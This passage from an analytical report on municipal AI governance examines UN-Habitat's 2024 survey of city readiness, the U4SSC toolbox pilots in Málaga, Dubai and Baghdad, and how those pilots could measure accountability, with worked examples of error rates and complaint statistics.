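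The same map outlines that help a planner bring water to a settlement could help another department clear it. The MoveTheNeedle.news article holds city officials responsible for how they apply the data, which communities receive investment, and how they justify those priorities. That division of responsibility is right, but the article does not name an official or describe a decision based on the map. If residents ask why their street got no pipes, the city will need a record of which map the planners used and what else they considered to give an answer.

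### Why some cases become known

These five cases are not a fair sample of what happens when cities use AI. The two in ITU's press release are success stories, and one of them is about software that a UN programme helped build. Journalists, who look for failures, uncovered the other two systems that went into use.

Openness also affects which cities can be studied. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, the city complied immediately, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. Most Dutch municipalities that use algorithms to look for welfare fraud keep them closed to reporters and researchers, citing privacy and intellectual property, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam agreed to share the outline of its model, and the public learned much more only because the city accidentally sent the training data too.

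As a result, the city that tested its system most carefully became famous for the system's bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. A city that doesn't measure bias has no embarrassing figures to disclose, so an official who reads the headlines could easily conclude that it is safer not to test for it.

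How much the public knows about a city's AI also depends on where the city is. Nayyar and colleagues note that many registers and similar projects concentrate on North America and Europe, and that governments elsewhere document their AI use less systematically. Reporters test a chatbot in New York within months, but a scoring system in a smaller city with no local newsroom may run for years without anyone outside the office knowing it exists.

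Refusals are probably the cases documented least often, since a system that a city never bought has no users, errors or victims to write about. Nayyar and colleagues designed their reporting template to include systems that governments have discontinued, so that others can learn from the failures. Registers could also include discontinued systems, along with those that a city considered and rejected.

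## Surveys of city capacity and the plan to test the toolbox

Journalists have looked closely at only a few cities. Surveys can cover many more, but their results depend on how well respondents know their city and how frank they are. UN-Habitat published a survey in 2024 on how prepared cities were to use AI responsibly, and the answers suggest that many cities would struggle to follow the toolbox.

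### Who answered UN-Habitat's survey

For *Global assessment of Responsible AI in cities* (2024), Ben Dhaou, Isagah and colleagues sent a questionnaire in English, French, Portuguese and Spanish to city managers, experts, researchers and others involved in urban AI. The lead researchers, who work at a United Nations University unit on digital government, also collected 70 case studies and discussed the findings with more than 100 people at an expert meeting.

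They report about 118 responses from 122 municipalities. These numbers fit together only if some responses covered more than one municipality. The responses came from 26 countries:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Ukraine |
| Latin America | Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay |
| Africa | Ethiopia, Gambia, Nigeria, South Africa |
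| Asia | India, Iran, Lebanon, Philippines |
| North America | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | Australia |

China, Japan, Indonesia, France and the United Kingdom are missing from the survey. Some respondents were consultants or external partners rather than city staff. A consultant may know one project well but may not know whether the city has a training budget.

### Skills, budgets, governance and procurement

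About 80% of the surveyed cities were testing AI or already using it. Far fewer had what they would need to follow the toolbox:

| What a city needs | Closest survey result |
|---|---|
| Staff who understand the system | More than 55% of civil servants were starting AI projects without the necessary knowledge |
| Money for training | 30% of respondents reported a dedicated and sufficient budget for AI skills |
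| Clear responsibility for AI | 15% of cities testing or using AI had a well-defined framework for governing it |
| Monitoring after launch | 38% of cities using AI tracked how well it performed |
| Reliable data | 52% of cities were unsure whether their data was reliable |
| Contracts that let the city see how a system works | 54% had purchasing requirements on the transparency of algorithms |

The figure for monitoring is the most worrying. ITU wants cities to ask when they should change their approach or stop using a system, but a city that doesn't track performance has little to base the answer on and will probably learn of problems from complaints or news reports.

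Among cities already using AI, 72% left its governance to the bodies that oversee their other information technology. Ben Dhaou and colleagues think this may not be enough. It could be sensible for a small town, provided someone on the IT committee knows the service concerned. A committee that is good at cybersecurity and budgets may still not notice that a benefits system treats a hospital stay as a missed deadline.

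The survey also found that deep AI expertise was more common among external consultants and partners than among city staff. Consultants can advise a city on choosing a model, but the city's own caseworkers have to question its output. Only 30% of cities had included policies on AI skills in their AI strategies. Cost was the most common obstacle to using AI, named by 58% of respondents, and training is easy to cut when a project is over budget because the software will still run without it.

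Cities' purchasing requirements for AI most often covered data protection (66%), followed by security (58%). Neither would help the head of benefits explain a score. The questionnaire covered only whether a requirement existed, so a city that demanded transparency in every tender could still have accepted a two-page brochure from the supplier.

Few cities had written down what each partner was responsible for. About 45% of respondents were concerned about who would remain responsible for a system throughout its life. The toolbox recommends settling this question at the start.

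### Why the results don't describe cities worldwide

UN-Habitat has used the survey to say that 36% of cities have ethical guidelines for AI and 20% have data protection regulations. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the world's cities. Even if the researchers had picked 118 cities at random, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 45% for guidelines and from 13% to 27% for regulations. They instead distributed the questionnaire through networks and other channels, and people with an interest in AI were probably more likely to fill it in.

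Comparisons between regions are even weaker. The six regions averaged about 20 responses each, so a single response moves an average region's percentage by about five points.

The 20% probably counts only the cities' own data protection regulations, since every respondent from a city already using AI reported a policy framework that covered personal data. If so, it doesn't mean that residents of the other 80% are unprotected. Respondents could say that data protection rules existed at city or national level, and a city without its own rules may be subject to a strict national law.

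Cities look less prepared to govern AI in the case studies than in the questionnaire. Of the surveyed cities that already used AI, 65% said they had their own AI strategy. But among the 70 case studies, Ben Dhaou and colleagues counted only three cities with dedicated measures for governing AI, and they name only two, Hong Kong and Barcelona. A strategy is not quite the same as a governance measure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some respondents overstated how prepared their cities were.

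UN-Habitat's November 2025 edition reports the same survey that Ben Dhaou and colleagues published in 2024. The sample and headline results match, and the edition's recommended citation is still dated 2024. Anyone who quotes it as 2025 data is using answers that were at least two years old when the toolbox came out. Cities have probably adopted much more AI since the survey, and some will have trained their staff.

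Still, if the survey's respondents were unusually interested in AI, other cities are unlikely to be much better prepared than theirs, most of which lacked money for training and didn't monitor their systems. The toolbox can give those cities a template for a monitoring plan, but they would still need staff to carry it out.

### Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad

The first three pilot cities are Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad, according to U4SSC. ITU and UN-Habitat have invited cities of all sizes to join the pilot in 2027. Participating cities are to test the guidance and tools, measure the impact and share their experience, which will help shape the next release. Other cities have until 31 March 2027 to express interest, about 15 weeks after the online session that introduces the toolbox.

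U4SSC has not announced which AI systems the pilots will cover, which departments will take part or who will judge the results. None of the three cities appears to have published its own plans by early December 2026. The cities differ so much that the same result would mean something different in each.

Málaga is subject to EU law, so it has to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk rules by December 2027 whether or not it uses the toolbox. If its oversight of benefit software improves during the trial, the law may be the reason. The city also hosted the 2026 congress of the Spanish Network of Smart Cities. Interempresas' *La Declaración de Málaga fija 11 compromisos para usar IA responsable* reports that the congress ended with a declaration of 11 commitments on using AI responsibly. These are the network's commitments, not a plan for the UN pilot.

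Dubai has the closest ties to U4SSC, since Okan Geray of its digital authority chairs the initiative. ITU's *Building a people-centered digital future for cities and communities* also includes the city among the users of U4SSC's indicators. Dubai should understand the toolbox easily, but a favourable result there will persuade fewer people than one from a city with no part in the initiative. The most interesting test for Dubai could be whether the toolbox leads it to reduce the autonomy of a system that already runs by itself.

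Baghdad could be the most informative of the three. UN-Habitat's survey received no response from Iraq, none of its 70 case studies is from there, and the questionnaire was not available in Arabic. So the survey provides no evidence about whether Baghdad has the staff, data or money needed to use the toolbox. If Baghdad's officials can't complete the templates, U4SSC will learn more than it would from a smooth trial in a city with a large digital department.

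All three are large cities. A town with one IT officer would face different problems, so U4SSC needs a few such towns among its volunteers before it can claim that the toolbox works for cities of all sizes.

### What U4SSC's indicators measure

U4SSC already has a system for measuring cities, and the pilots may well use it. It consists of 91 indicators from an ITU standard called Y.4903. U4SSC groups them into three dimensions, and a breakdown by Smiciklas, in *Implementing ITU-T International Standards to Shape Smart Sustainable Cities*, gives the number in each:

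| Dimension | Indicators | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 45 | Digital infrastructure, employment, innovation |
| Environment | 17 | Air quality, energy, waste |
| Society and culture | 29 | Housing, health, safety, education |

These subjects describe the condition of a whole city. None of them covers whether an official can overrule an AI system, how many automated recommendations staff overturn, or how many residents complain successfully. A city could therefore improve on all 91 even if its benefits office wrongly flagged more people every year.

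*Performance, Impact, and Maturity Assessment of Digital Transformation in People-Centred Cities* (Smiciklas, 2025), a new guide with 100 indicators, comes closer. It is meant to let cities compare their progress, find gaps and decide what to do first. For an online benefits service, U4SSC's three stages of capabilities, use and outcomes might cover whether the online form exists, how many applicants use it, and whether they receive their money sooner.

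A city could do well on all three and still have a faulty risk score behind the form. Most applicants might be paid faster while the software sent a minority to investigators for no good reason. U4SSC's summary of the 100 indicators doesn't mention human control, overturned decisions or successful complaints. One of the 100 may touch on complaints, but anyone running a pilot to test accountability shouldn't count on finding a suitable measure there. The companion report on AI-driven indicators won't supply one either, because it is about using AI to measure cities.

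For verification reports such as Bonao's, an independent verifier checks whether the city's data meets the collection method's requirements, according to U4SSC's *Verification Reports*. The verifier for Anyang, South Korea, was John Smiciklas (U4SSC, 2023), who also co-leads the group behind the new assessment framework. The verifier is therefore independent of the city but not necessarily of U4SSC.

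Verification is useful because cities are tempted to make themselves look good. But it shows only that a city reported its figures properly, not that the city is well run. In an example Smiciklas gives, a city reported 89 of the 91 indicators and the verifier accepted all 89, a rate of 98%. The rate would be the same if those figures showed very poor results. A verifier who confirms that Bonao measured its air quality correctly also has no reason to check benefits files or ask caseworkers when they last overruled the software.

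On 16 November 2026, twelve days after the toolbox's launch, leaders at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, issued a Global Call to Action that urges governments, cities and companies to adopt shared ways of measuring progress. Nkosi (2026), in *COP31 leaders call for AI, digital twins and IoT*, reports that the call recommends U4SSC's indicators as a common basis, in line with UN-Habitat's framework for monitoring cities. ITU convened the meeting with the conference presidency, in collaboration with UN-Habitat. Two of the three bodies that coordinate U4SSC therefore helped organise the event that endorsed its indicators.

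The call is about climate resilience, so common measures of energy, waste and air quality make sense. It also promotes AI, networks of sensors, and digital twins, which are computer models of real systems such as a water supply. A city that answers the call may therefore end up with more AI and more indicators, but residents could not use those indicators to find out who is responsible when the AI is wrong. Participants discussed a follow-up mechanism to monitor progress after the conference. A few measures of accountability would fit well there, but Nkosi mentions no plan to add them.

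### What a pilot would need to record

A pilot can easily show that officials were able to fill in the templates. That is worth knowing, but U4SSC would need different records to find out whether the toolbox made anyone more accountable or protected residents from mistakes. Five kinds would cover most of it:

| Record | What to write down | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Errors, complaints and reply times before the city changes anything | Last year's records may be incomplete |
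| Errors found | Mistakes in a random sample of decisions, judged by outsiders | Staff who look harder find more errors |
| Decisions changed | Each time an official departs from the software, and whether that was right | More departures may mean more new mistakes |
| Complaints upheld | Complaints received, passed to someone with authority, and upheld | A rise may mean only that complaining has become easier |
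| Systems stopped | Every system refused, suspended or withdrawn, with the reason and the official's name | A city may volunteer only its safest systems |

The baseline is the most urgent because a city can't collect it later. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias as well as the software's, so it could tell that the software was no improvement. The three pilot cities should collect their baselines before they train anyone or rewrite a procedure.

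Complaint figures are easy to misread, because upheld complaints can rise while fewer people are left with a wrong decision. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 applications in the year before a pilot, 100 of them wrongly, and corrects ten of those after complaints. The next year it again refuses 1,000, but only 80 wrongly, and corrects 32 of those after complaints. Upheld complaints have more than tripled, but the number of people left with a wrong refusal has fallen from 90 to 48. The office can know this only if outsiders also check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody complained about.

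A baseline alone isn't enough, because other things change during a year. The Colorado officials wrote better questions during their trial even without the AI tool. A city with several district offices could draw lots, start half of them on the toolbox in January and let the rest wait until the following year. Suppose outsiders recheck 400 decisions in each group before the trial and another 400 afterwards:

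| Offices | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Using the toolbox | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Waiting | 40 of 400 (10%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |

The error rate fell by five percentage points in the first group and by two in the second, so the best estimate of the toolbox's effect is three points. This estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time. If each of the four samples had 1,600 decisions instead of 400, that probability would be about 3%, but few cities could afford to have outsiders recheck 6,400 files.

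Test files with planted errors are a cheaper way to measure human control. If caseworkers catch 80 of 200 planted errors before the trial and 120 of 200 after it, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The city would again need the waiting offices for comparison. It would also need to include correct recommendations in the test files, or staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test only shows whether people can catch the mistakes someone thought to plant, so it should supplement the random sample of real decisions, even if that sample is small.

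When a city has only a dozen AI systems, the number it has stopped means little. It is more useful to know when each problem was found and when the system was stopped. If monitoring revealed a problem in March and the head of benefits suspended the software in April, somebody was in control. But if the supplier's contract kept the software running until December despite her request in March, the city would know that its contracts can delay a suspension.

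ITU and UN-Habitat helped write the toolbox and are now recruiting the cities that will test it, so they have a stake in good results. They could reduce that problem by having an outside university or audit office choose the measures before the trials begin, and by requiring every pilot city to publish its figures whatever the results. A mayor might hesitate to agree, given how much bad publicity Amsterdam got for its honesty. But if cities can leave their failures unreported, the next release of the toolbox will draw mainly on the trials that went well.
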